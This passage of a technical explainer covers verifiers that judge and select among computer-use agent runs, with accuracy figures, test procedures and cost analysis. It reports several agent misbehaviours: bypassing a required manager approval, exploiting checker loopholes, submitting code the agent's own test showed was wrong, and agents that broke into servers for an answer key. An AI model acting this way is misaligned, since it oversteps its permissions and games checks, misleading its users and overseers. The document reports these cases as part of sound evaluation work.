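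5. The general model discards irrelevant claims, including any about changes that the checking agent made itself.
6. It compares the remaining claims, notes where they confirm or contradict each other, and accepts or rejects the run.

In one example, the user wanted to move a note called shy_king_copy.md from the StudyGuides folder to MeetingMinutes. The agent did this in 11 steps and finished with the StudyGuides folder on screen. A judge that saw only the recording wrongly rejected the run because the crowded final screen listed a similarly named file, final_shy_king_copy.md. ProRe had a checking agent look for the note in MeetingMinutes. It found the note in five steps, and ProRe accepted the run.

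The method relies on a task being easier to check than to do. To check a new contact, an agent only has to find the right page, while creating the contact requires a series of correct entries. On AndroidWorld, V-Droid completed 66.7% of the checking tasks, compared with 53.6% of the original tasks, and needed an average of 6.2 steps instead of 14.7. On AndroidLab, another phone benchmark, it completed 65.9% of the checks and 27.5% of the tasks.

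A third of the checks on AndroidWorld still failed. ProRe can be right more often than its checking agent because the general model also has the claims from the original run. But the checking task can be wrong. In one case, the original agent had to read expenses from a note and enter them in an expense app, and the general model told the checking agent to look for the entries in the note-taking app.

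### What ProRe gained

Across runs by three phone agents, ProRe was 93.7% accurate on average. StepCritic, the best of the four other verifiers, was 88.4% accurate when given the full recording. One of the agents, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, succeeded on only 7.9% of its runs, so a verifier that rejected everything would have been 92.1% accurate on them. V-Droid's runs are a better test because about half of them succeeded. On those runs, ProRe was 93.1% accurate and StepCritic 89.6%.

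Dai and colleagues also tested ProRe without inspection. The published shares of correct and incorrect verdicts imply that recall was about 93% with or without inspection, but that inspection cut the false-positive rate from about 16% to 7%. For an agent that succeeds on half its runs of every task, this raises the limit given by the earlier formula from 0.85 to 0.93. If the test had 116 runs, as the percentages suggest, there were only five fewer false acceptances with inspection.

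A poor checking agent can cancel this benefit. When UI-TARS-72B did the checking instead of V-Droid, accuracy fell to 86.2%, below the 88.8% the general model reached without inspection. Developers therefore need to test the checking agent separately before relying on its findings.

V-Droid's success rate rose from 56.5% to 67.2% when ProRe selected among its repeated runs by early stopping, a gain 3.9 points larger than with the other verifiers. V-Droid reached 63% in two runs with ProRe but needed at least five with the other verifiers. As in the phone study, the final rate is far below the 94% limit that the formula gives for equally hard tasks.

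ProRe costs about $0.06 per verdict, compared with $0.01 to $0.02 for the verifiers that only read recordings. In the published breakdown, almost all of this goes to writing the checking task and processing the claims, so it seems to leave out the checking agent's computing time. The extra cost is still small if the runs themselves are expensive. Dai and colleagues use about $0.92 per run in their cost estimate. At that price, two runs with ProRe cost at most $1.97, while five runs with StepCritic cost up to about $4.70.

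### Inspecting only when the recording is not enough

ProRe sends out its checking agent even when the recording is already enough to judge the result. Cui and colleagues designed their verifier, VAGEN, to avoid this unnecessary work. It starts with the evidence that takes the least work to gather and stops as soon as it has enough. A single model does all the checking in three stages, and in the main tests that model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

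1. It reads a list of the agent's actions and looks at the final screenshot.
2. If the outcome is unclear, it opens earlier screenshots from the steps that seem important.
3. If it still cannot decide, it inspects the machine by running commands or by using the mouse and keyboard.

Another model prepares the list of actions beforehand. It keeps the agent's observations and actions but removes the agent's plans and reasoning, which may be wrong. On the Do Not Disturb task, VAGEN checked two earlier screenshots, which were inconclusive. It then found a notification still showing on the desktop, opened the panel and found that the switch was off. It confirmed this with system commands and rejected the run.

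The researchers compared VAGEN with other verifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5's OSWorld runs, using the same judge model throughout. Because OSWorld's scripts sometimes reject valid solutions, two people reviewed the runs the scripts had failed and agreed that 34 were successes. They also reviewed the runs the scripts had passed and found no errors. The table uses the corrected labels. Its false-positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, and its last two columns apply the earlier formula to an agent that succeeds on half its runs of every task.

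| Verifier | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Predicted success, 3 runs | Predicted limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZeroGUI, screenshots only | 83.7% | 88.2% | 25% | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| ProRe | 87.3% | 90.8% | 19% | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | 95.2% | 11% | 0.81 | 0.89 |

By this calculation, three runs with VAGEN would do better than an unlimited number with ZeroGUI. VAGEN's advantage over ProRe is less certain. Measured against the original scripts, VAGEN was 83.1% accurate and ProRe 80.2%. On AndroidWorld, the figures were 93.1% and 91.4%, a difference of two runs out of 116.

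Inspecting the machine accounts for only part of VAGEN's advantage. When the researchers removed its ability to run commands and use the mouse and keyboard, accuracy against the scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%. That was still slightly better than ZeroGUI's 77.2%, and VAGEN viewed fewer than half as many screenshots. Removing only the mouse and keyboard reduced accuracy more (to 79.4%) than removing only the commands (to 82.0%), so much of the useful evidence on a desktop is evidently easier to reach through the ordinary interface.

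### Repeated checks and the selection result

A developer may want several verdicts on the same run, but one inspection can alter the machine before the next begins. Restoring the machine each time is slow, and repeating the agent's actions may lead to a different result. Cui and colleagues avoid having to do either by limiting VAGEN to read-only checks, such as opening a file without editing it. VAGEN can then inspect the same machine several times, and the final verdict is the majority verdict.

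Of the verifiers tested, VAGEN improved most from this repetition. It improved slightly less without the read-only limit, which suggests that its inspections seldom changed anything important. The limit relies on prompt instructions and a second model that reviews proposed actions, so the verifier can still make changes. As with other verifiers, repetition is unlikely to correct a misunderstanding of the request.

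To choose among runs, VAGEN rates its confidence in each verdict as low, medium or high. The system keeps an accepted run with the highest confidence, or a random run if VAGEN accepts none. With five runs to choose from, it matched the success rate that the other verifiers reached with eight.

VAGEN needed fewer runs, but checking them used much of the computation saved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 28.5 steps per OSWorld run, and VAGEN averaged 17.4 steps to check one. Five runs with checks would therefore take about 230 steps, nearly the same as eight unchecked runs, which would take about 228. VAGEN's steps probably take less computation on average, because some only open an old screenshot or run a short command.

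### Setting the requirements without the agent's account

An inspection can also fail because the verifier checks the wrong thing. If an agent reports that all the provided tests pass, a verifier may only confirm that they do, even though the user asked for more than the tests cover. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by having a model write the requirements before it is given any information about the run, using only the task and basic information about the starting files.

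1. One model lists the claims that the agent's work depends on, using the recorded run and final answer.
2. Another writes the requirements for the final result, without seeing the recording, the answer or the finished files.
3. A critic looks for gaps, such as a wrong result that would meet every requirement, and for requirements that a correct result could fail.
4. For each requirement, one model proposes a check, another runs it in a copy of the finished environment, and a third reviews the evidence.
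5. An ordinary program combines the findings into a verdict, and the system ranks the runs by their verdicts.

The ordinary program can give five verdicts: verified, supported, partial, unverified and refuted. A run is "supported" if every check succeeded but some of the evidence was limited. It is "partial" if some checks were impossible and the rest succeeded. A check that crashes or whose evidence fails review cannot count in the run's favour. A violation of an essential requirement leads to "refuted" only if the evidence is conclusive.

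The test used five recorded runs on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The researchers repeated each run's commands in the task's official environment to reconstruct the final files. On the 36 tasks where some runs passed and others failed, Agent-as-a-Verifier received credit on 30, and LLM-as-a-Verifier, which compares recorded runs in pairs, received credit on 24. Both used GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge model.

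The scoring rule could inflate this result. A task counted as solved if any of the runs tied for first place had passed, but a user receives only one run. If a passing run and a failing run tie, choosing between them at random succeeds half the time, but the rule gives full credit. A verifier that gave all five runs the same verdict on every task would score 36 out of 36.

The published totals do not show how many ties there were. Twelve ties, each between a good run and a bad one, would be enough on average to erase the six-task lead. The paper also gives two rules for ranking runs with the same verdict. In the main text, the run that violates fewer optional requirements ranks higher, while in the appendix it is the run with the larger share of verified requirements. The appendix rule would probably leave fewer ties.

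The comparison also put LLM-as-a-Verifier at a disadvantage. The method normally uses token probabilities to separate similar runs, but GPT-5.6 Luna does not provide them. Without them, more than three-quarters of the method's scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. With probabilities from another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LLM-as-a-Verifier had already solved about 28 of the same 36 tasks. Four ties of the kind described above would cancel the remaining lead.

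### What its mistakes have in common

Agent-as-a-Verifier missed six tasks, for three reasons. On two, it inspected the result but accepted a failed run because it compared the result with something else the agent had produced, which was also wrong. One of these tasks involved a damaged database, and the verifier used the agent's repaired copy as evidence that the repair was correct.

On two other tasks, the verifier rejected the only successful run because it read the instructions too literally. One request named three software libraries, and it rejected a program for also using a standard part of Python. On the last two tasks, it could not run the decisive check. One of these tasks required an image-segmentation model that did not work in its isolated environment.

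A stronger judge model, GPT-5.6 Terra, corrected some mistakes about where to find evidence. It still accepted the circular evidence in the database task and rejected the program because of the extra library. Better access to the machine and better judgement of the request are therefore separate improvements, and a developer may need both.

The system also found an error that the benchmark had missed. The task was to write a fast program that computes the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and its eigenvector. After trying 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one with very large entries for which the program gave a wrong eigenvector. One of the agent's own tests had revealed the same kind of failure, but the agent submitted the program anyway. The benchmark passed the run because its correctness tests used only one ordinary random matrix of each size.

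Checking a run this way takes tens of minutes, while a standard agent produces one in about three. A developer could make several more runs in that time, but they would add little on this benchmark. On 86 of the 89 tasks, at least one of the five runs had succeeded, so more runs could have raised the upper limit by only three tasks. Agent-as-a-Verifier received credit on 80, so perfect selection among the existing runs could have gained six.

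### When checking changes the result

Inspecting a result can change it. Opening an email may mark it as read, and a stray click may save an unfinished document. ProRe's instructions are to discard claims about changes the checking agent itself made, but this protects the verdict only if the general model recognizes those changes, and it does not undo them.

Changes that a verifier makes while inspecting a result matter more for selection than for training. A developer who uses verdicts only to train an agent can delete the machine afterwards, but a user keeps the chosen result, including those changes. The safest procedure is to save a copy when the agent finishes, have the verifier inspect a duplicate, and give the user the untouched copy.

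*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar procedure on AndroidWorld. It saves the phone's state after each run, so it can repeat an inspection from the same point. Restoring that state takes about 15 seconds, and an inspection takes about 100. The verifier can use only a fixed list of reading commands, and the system compares the stored data before and after to detect changes. These measures give stronger protection than an instruction in a prompt.

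On OSWorld, the system's false-positive rate was 13.9%, compared with 27.9% for a judge that saw only the final screenshot. Its recall was slightly lower (71.3% versus 75.0%) because it can decline to decide, which the researchers counted as a rejection. The screenshot judge is a weak baseline, since other verifiers see much more of the recording. A stronger comparison is with checking scripts that a model wrote for each task, which had a false-positive rate of 25.9%. The model wrote these scripts without looking at how the application stored its data, so they sometimes searched in the wrong place.

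Restoring a state by repeating the agent's actions is harder than saving and restoring an emulated phone, because an unsaved edit or an open dialog box may not reappear. In *VeriCUA*, a separate system with the same name, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore allow only one inspection of each finished run during training. For their tests, they repeated each run six times and kept only those with the same outcome every time, so their accuracy figures describe runs that are unusually easy to reproduce.

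### Knowing where to look and when to stop

Wang and colleagues' system divides the work much as ProRe does: one model decides what to check, and an agent carries out the checks. They trained the first model to choose useful checks and avoid unnecessary ones. A correct verdict earned 1 point without an inspection and 0.7 with one. A wrong verdict lost 0.7 points without an inspection and 0.3 with one. This scoring therefore favored inspection only when the recording was likely to mislead the model.

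One task required speaker notes on every slide of a presentation. The untrained GPT-5.4 instructed the checking agent to compare all the slides, and the agent kept scrolling without reaching an answer. The trained model instructed the agent to look for a slide without notes, and one such slide was enough to reject the run.

On OSWorld, the trained four-billion-parameter model agreed with the benchmark checkers on 74.1% of runs with no inspections and on 82.0% when it could request two. Most of the gain came from the first inspection. The model was trained with inspections available, so the comparison may overstate how much they would help another verifier.

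Prompted GPT-5.4 and the untrained four-billion-parameter model each agreed with the checkers on 68% to 70% of runs, averaged over desktop, phone and web tasks. Training raised the smaller model's agreement to 74.1%. On OSWorld, however, prompted GPT-5.4 reached 81.9%, almost the same as the trained model.

A small untrained model may be a better verifier when it doesn't use the computer to look for evidence. With the same four-billion-parameter model as the verifier, agreement on OSWorld was 65.3% in VAGEN and 71.5% in ZeroGUI, which only reads screenshots. Using a computer to find evidence is itself an agent task, and a weak verifier can get lost or misread what it finds.

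### Effects that an inspection cannot see

Even a good verifier lacks access to some evidence. It can find an email in the sender's outbox but usually cannot check whether the email arrived. A website may show that an order exists without showing whether the agent also changed the customer's saved address. If the agent deleted a file, the verifier may need a record of the starting state to detect that the file existed.

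Research systems often have more access than an ordinary user would give them. The AndroidWorld verifier built by Sun, Yu and colleagues has administrator access to the emulated phone and can read every data store that the benchmark's checkers use. When limited to the visible interface, it reached a verdict on 45% of runs instead of 82%, and its recall fell from 87.9% to 57.6%. It wrongly accepted three of 41 failed runs with either level of access. A developer should test a verifier with the permissions it will have when deployed.

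An agent can also reach the right final state in the wrong way. In another example from *ThinkingBox*, a traveler asked to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room. Company policy required a manager's approval first, but the agent made the change without it in 15 of 20 attempts. A verifier that checked only the room type would have accepted all 15. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the paper on the same test environment, describes checks for such side effects as well as for the requested result. These checks require access to the company's records and somebody who knows which rules apply.

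When a verifier cannot obtain the evidence it needs, it should return no verdict instead of guessing. For example, if a bank's website never shows whether a payment has gone through, running the agent again will not resolve the uncertainty and may make the payment twice, so the system should stop after the first run and ask the user to check.

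## Checking that selection helps, and finding out why it fails

Published results are a poor guide to how well selection will work with a particular agent, verifier and set of requests. A developer can measure this with a few hundred labelled runs, which also show whether the agent or the verifier is limiting the result.

### How to test a selection system

1. Collect about 100 tasks like the ones users will ask for. None of them should have played a part in training the verifier, writing its prompt or setting its threshold.
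2. Make five runs of each task, all from the same starting state.
3. Label all 500 runs without looking at the verifier's scores. If a script does the labelling, have people recheck a sample of its passes as well as its failures.
4. Have the verifier score the runs.
5. Calculate the single-run average, pass@N and the success rate of the selected runs, for one to five runs.
6. On the mixed-outcome tasks, compare the verifier's choices with a random choice.
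7. Calculate a confidence interval for the gain, treating each task as one observation.

Public benchmark tasks are convenient for step 1, but the agent may have learned them. The replay script that D'Oro and colleagues tested showed how well memorized actions can work when the starting state never changes. Changing the names, dates and files in each task makes memorization less useful.

Step 5 needs no extra runs. Five runs contain ten possible pairs and ten possible trios, so the developer can apply the selection rule to each of these and average the results. Averaging also removes the chance effect of run order, which affected the phone study.

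### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose the test gives these invented results.

| Successful runs out of five | Tasks | Tasks where the verifier chose a success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 |

Of the 500 runs, 290 succeeded, so the single-run average is 58%. At least one run succeeded on 75 tasks, and the verifier chose a successful run on 65 of them. Selection therefore gained seven of the 17 available percentage points, or 41%. On the 35 tasks with both successful and failed runs, the verifier chose a successful run 25 times (71%), while a random choice would have done so 18 times on average (51%).

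For the confidence interval, take each task and subtract the share of its runs that succeeded from the result of the chosen run (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). If two of five runs succeeded and the verifier chose one of them, the difference is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If it chose a failure, the difference is −0.4. On the 65 tasks without mixed outcomes, it is zero. Here the differences have a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.264, so the 95% interval is

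$$0.07 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.264}{\sqrt{100}}$$

or 1.8 to 12.2 percentage points. Selection almost certainly helps, but the test can't distinguish a small gain from a large one. The share of the available gain is just as uncertain, at roughly 13% to 70%.

A developer who looked only at the 65% success rate, instead of subtracting task by task, would wrongly conclude that the gain might be zero, because that rate's interval of about 56% to 74% includes 58%. Treating the 500 runs as independent makes the interval too narrow.

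A developer would need a much larger test to detect a small gain. With this much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gain would take about 600 tasks. On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, the interval would extend almost five points either way, which is more than the 3.5 points that Behavior Judge gained there.

### A verifier that is 90% accurate and useless

Another verifier might ignore the runs and only recognize which tasks this agent usually solves. It would accept every run of those tasks and reject every run of the others. It would be right about all 325 runs of the tasks that the agent always or never solves. On the mixed-outcome tasks, it would be right about 125 of 175 runs, because its verdict always matches the task's more common outcome. Its overall accuracy would be 450 out of 500, or 90%.

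It is useless for selection because all five runs of a task get the same verdict. The system therefore picks among them at random and succeeds 58% of the time.

Such shortcuts also occur in real test sets. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 methods of auditing agents. On one of six sources of agent configurations, a rule that used only the order of the declarations got a perfect score. Developers should therefore include a baseline verifier that is given the request but not the run. If the real verifier is barely more accurate than this baseline, its accuracy comes mostly from judging the task.

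The pairwise accuracy that Kwok and colleagues measured on terminal runs avoids this problem. With ties worth half, the useless verifier gets exactly 50%.

### Reading the curves

How success changes as runs are added helps to identify the cause of a disappointing result. The second row below is the verifier from the example, and the third is the one that recognizes only the task. The verifier in the last row gives its highest score to the same kind of attractive failure on 21 of the 35 mixed-outcome tasks, and otherwise ranks the runs correctly.

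| | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs | 4 runs | 5 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass@N | 58.0% | 66.5% | 70.6% | 73.2% | 75.0% |
| Verifier in the example | 58.0% | 61.7% | 63.4% | 64.4% | 65.0% |
| Verifier that recognizes only the task | 58.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Verifier with a favorite kind of failure | 58.0% | 62.8% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 54.0% |

If pass@N had stayed near 58%, the agent would be the limit and no verifier could help. The smaller phone agent in the AdaptRubric study was close to this case, as eight runs raised its coverage by only six points. In that case, the developer needs more varied runs, a second model or a better agent. But a few never-solved tasks are worth inspecting first, because some may be impossible or have a faulty checker.

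If pass@N rises and the selected result doesn't, the verifier is the limit. It may be receiving too little evidence or misjudging the evidence it has. Zhao and colleagues point out that a weak score alone doesn't show which. One way to find out is to take the tasks where the verifier chose wrongly and give a person exactly the same input. If the person can't find the good run either, the verifier needs more screenshots or access to the finished machine. If the good run is obvious to the person, the verifier needs a better model or prompt.

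More reasoning doesn't always improve a model's judgement. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label each step of agents' runs, including whether the step's goal was possible. People marked the goal impossible in 15.3% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at its maximum reasoning setting, though the extra reasoning improved most of its other judgements. A developer whose users make impossible requests should separately measure how well the model judges them.

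If the selected result falls as N grows, as in the last row, the larger groups are turning up more failed runs that the verifier scores too highly, which is the over-optimization described earlier. With two runs, this verifier looks better than the one in the example, so a test with only two runs would have picked the wrong verifier. The quickest way to diagnose the problem is to read the failed runs that the verifier chose from five but that were missing from the smaller groups, because they often have something in common.

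### Runs that look better than they are

A tidy presentation is one such feature. Composio's *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks* describes a run in which GLM-5.2 had to find the support tickets that had missed a deadline. After six and a half minutes and 927,000 tokens, it gave a wrong answer with the right format, timestamps and structure. Composio thought a person skimming the answer would almost certainly have approved it. This is a single case, but it is consistent with the ZeroGUI test, in which the judge accepted more false reports of success when it was shown the agent's own words.

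Length can mislead in the same way. Behavior Judge once preferred a run because its narrative contained more actions. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Claude Opus 5 spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal, so a long record is weak evidence of thorough work.

A developer can test for both biases. They can replace the agent's closing message in some failed runs with a confident claim of success, then score the runs again. The scores shouldn't rise. To test for length bias, they can compare failed runs of the same task and see whether the longer ones score higher.

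### Verifiers from the agent's own family

A verifier may also favor runs by its own model family. GPT-5.6 Sol judged *OSWorld-Pro*'s main results and ranked four Claude models above itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found this reassuring, but it is weak evidence against bias, because a judge could add several points to its own score and still come fifth. The three GPT-5.6 models also received the highest shares of completed subgoals, about 93%, while no Claude model exceeded 91%. Claude models completed more whole tasks, so the difference may be real. Human labels on each family's runs would be needed to determine whether it is.

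*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) is an example of this overlap. Its OSWorld 2.0 evaluation used the same Qwen model configuration for the agent, for the simulated user and in the benchmark's grader. This probably affects the score only modestly, because code decides most of the benchmark's points.

If all the runs come from one agent, a verifier's constant preference for that agent's model family does no harm, because every run gets the same bonus. In a pool of runs from different models, that preference can make the verifier choose a worse model's run. In both cases, a verifier built on the same model as the agent may misread a request the same way the agent does and accept every run that makes the mistake. Comparing the false-positive rates of two verifiers from different companies on the same labelled failures would reveal these shared mistakes.

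### Satisfying the checker without doing the task

A run can also pass a check without doing what the user asked. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes a search for such loopholes before the benchmark's release. In its example, the user wants the shortest walking route but the checker examines only the waypoints, so a driving route would pass.

*Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a simulated copy of the Chinese app Meituan. In the real app, tapping "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation and leaves the setting unchanged. In the copy, the first tap switched the setting off, so an attempt that would have failed in the real app passed a check of the setting's final value.

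Sometimes the environment falsely reports that an agent's action succeeded. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), the medical-records benchmark MedAgentBench passes only read requests to its simulated records system. If an agent tries to change a record, the benchmark checks the format of the request and returns a success message, but the record stays the same. A verifier that reads the recording of the attempt would see that message, and would have to inspect the medical record to find that nothing had changed.

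Capable agents may also look for the answers to an evaluation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which agents broke into third-party servers to get the answer key. But an audit shouldn't depend on proving intent. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) counts a score as a measurement failure if it overstates what the agent can do, whether or not the agent exploited anything.

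Loopholes in the checker are a particular problem for selection. A verifier trained on the checker's labels learns to accept the same loopholes, and extra runs make it more likely that at least one candidate exploits them. The measured gain then rises along with the number of bad results that users receive. Rechecking some of the selected runs that passed is the only step in the procedure that would catch this.

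### When the benchmark marks a good run as a failure

Dong, Ma and colleagues measured the opposite error in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026). They had two language models from different companies review 150 public runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had scored as failures. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed.

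They found that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its result. The other seven cases involved broken tasks, such as an OSWorld request for the battery percentage on a virtual machine without a battery. Another five runs were unclear. The error rate was 17.5% on OSWorld (10 of 57) and zero on WorkArena (0 of 24), a benchmark of business software.

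The 95% interval for the overall rate is 10.4% to 22.0%, and disagreement among the reviewers adds to the uncertainty. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one group of people. Without screenshots, the two models found only 8 and 6 wrongly rejected successes, compared with 14 and 10 when they had them.

Suppose the labels in the 100-task example came from a checker with the audit's average error rate. About 22 of the 210 recorded failures would really be successes, and the checker would be rejecting about 7% of all successful runs. If it rejected them at random, a true gain of 7.5 points from selection would be measured as 7.

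The effect on mixed-outcome tasks is worse. If an agent succeeds in all five runs, there is a 31% chance that the checker marks at least one as a failure. The task then looks mixed even though every run is correct. No verifier can predict which run the checker will reject, so even a perfect verifier would seem to make mistakes.

Real checkers usually err systematically, by rejecting one valid way of doing a task. If the agent always does the task that way, the task counts as never solved, which lowers every score without affecting the comparison between verifiers. If only some runs do it that way, a verifier loses credit whenever it picks one of those runs.

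A developer who corrects the labels must therefore review all the runs of a task, including those the verifier didn't choose. The Behavior Judge review left those out. Dong and colleagues audited no passing runs, so they report no rate of false passes. The VAGEN researchers found no false passes on OSWorld, but other benchmarks may be less strict.

In the audit, 36 of the 122 genuine failures were mainly due to the agent repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. A simple filter can detect repeated actions with unchanged screenshots before the developer pays for a verdict. Dong and colleagues haven't tested such a filter, and it could wrongly flag an agent that is waiting for a page to load.

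### Where the benchmarks stand

According to Yutori's ranking, the best agents had passed 85% on OSWorld by August 2026. OSWorld-Pro, released in September, is harder. Its 305 tasks have an average of 9.2 subgoals, each of which depends on earlier ones, and a task counts as solved only if the agent completes every feasible subgoal. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 77.7%. The gap between the two benchmarks is wider for open models. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2% on OSWorld and 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro. MobileWorld also tests longer tasks on phones, across several apps.

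OSWorld 2.0 needs more care because its published scores use two measures. Epoch AI explains that binary, or strict, accuracy is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints each, so an agent can pass all but one and still fail the task under strict accuracy. The best strict accuracy at the June launch was 20.6%, and the same agent's partial score was 54.8%.

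Later reports mostly give the partial score first. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) notes that the official ranking hasn't changed since June 25, so newer figures come from other reports. Steel.dev, which collects these figures with notes on how each run was done, and the software company Vellum also give some of the strict scores. The highest figure is on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, for a model the company released on November 9, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

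| Agent | Version of the benchmark | Partial score | Strict score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Original, June | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, run by Snorkel AI | Not stated | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, run by Meta | August | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, run by Anthropic | August, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, run by Anthropic | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks only | 89.3% | Not given |

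The scores of 20.6% and 89.3% are therefore not directly comparable. Agents have clearly improved, but the tasks and grading changed too. Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 at 83.5% on OSWorld 2.1, 5.6 points above the same model's earlier score. Results also depend on who runs the test. Vellum, citing Anthropic's comparison, reports a strict score of 39.6% for Opus 5, while Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, measured 31.4%.

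A selection test should use the strict score, because a user who asked for an expense claim needs a finished one. The partial score is useful for ranking failed runs, since a nearly complete result may save the user work.

### When there is little left to gain

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time leaves at most ten points for selection to gain, and some of those are out of reach. Epoch AI found faulty tasks in OSWorld, so many of the remaining failures may be due to faults in the benchmark. If five runs raised coverage to 94% and the verifier captured 40% of that increase, the gain would be 1.6 points, or about six tasks, which is roughly how much single runs of the whole benchmark normally vary. OSWorld is therefore no longer very useful for measuring selection with the strongest agents, although it still works for weaker ones.

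A small gain in points can be valuable to users, though. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of failures.

OSWorld 2.0 has far more failures, but selection can help only on tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail. According to Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, the best agents complete almost none of the longest workflows, whatever the step limit, so selection would rarely have a successful run to choose. Steel.dev puts one pass through the 108 tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 at about $3,870, or $36 per task, so five passes would cost over $19,000. For work this long, it may be better to save the machine's state after each stage and repeat only the stage that failed.

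OSWorld-Pro leaves cheaper agents more room to improve, but its scores come from GPT-5.6 Sol. If a developer also used that model as the verifier, the test labels would contain some of the verifier's own mistakes, so the final labels should come from people or a different model.

### More runs, a better verifier or a stronger agent

The measurements from the 100-task test are enough for a rough comparison. If $m$ is the single-run average, $C_N$ is pass@N and $s$ is the share of the available gain that the verifier captures, the selected result is

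$$m + s\,(C_N - m)$$

More runs raise $C_N$, a better verifier raises $s$, and a stronger agent raises $m$. The three are not fully independent, because a new agent can change the verifier's accuracy and $s$ can fall as $N$ grows.

Suppose a run costs $1, a verdict costs 10 cents, and the developer currently makes three runs per task. Each task then costs $3.30 and succeeds 63.4% of the time. The developer could instead spend $5.50 per task in three ways.

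| Option | What $5.50 buys | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More runs | Five runs with the same verifier | 65.0% |
| Better verifier | Three runs with verdicts at 83 cents each | Above 65.0% if it captures more than 56% of the available gain, up from 43% |
| Stronger agent | One run at $5.50 | Above 65.0% if the agent succeeds that often alone |

The developer can test the better verifier by scoring existing runs, so this option takes the fewest resources to investigate. The jump from 43% to 56% is realistic if the present verifier is weak, judging by the gains from stronger judge models in the Behavior Judge experiments.

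The decision can then go in this order.

1. Discard any agent that another one beats on success, cost and time. *cua-speedrun* (2026) compares agents on OSWorld in this way.
2. If a stronger agent's single run succeeds more often than the present agent's pass@N at the same total cost, switch. No verifier could close that gap.
3. Otherwise, score the existing runs with a better verifier, and adopt it if it passes the break-even point.
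4. Add runs only while the next success is worth its price.

Prices can make the first step decisive. On OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 74.8% of tasks at $9.56 per task, while GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 74.4% at $0.51. Judging a run with Sol at maximum effort cost about 82 cents, so one Sol run costs about as much as seven Luna runs, each judged by Sol. But a cheaper agent isn't always better value. Two runs of Qwen 3.8 Flash Next cost $0.40 in total, slightly less than one Luna run, but a single Qwen run succeeds only 55.1% of the time. Even a perfect choice between the two runs would probably succeed less often than one Luna run.

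For step 4, Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the full cost per verified success, including the verifier and the machines. In the example this is $1.72 for single runs, $5.21 with three runs and $8.46 with five. Each additional success costs much more than these averages. Going from one run to three costs an extra $230 per 100 tasks and solves 5.4 more, or about $43 for each additional success. Going from three to five costs $138 for each additional success, which would be too much for renaming files but might be worth it for a tax return.
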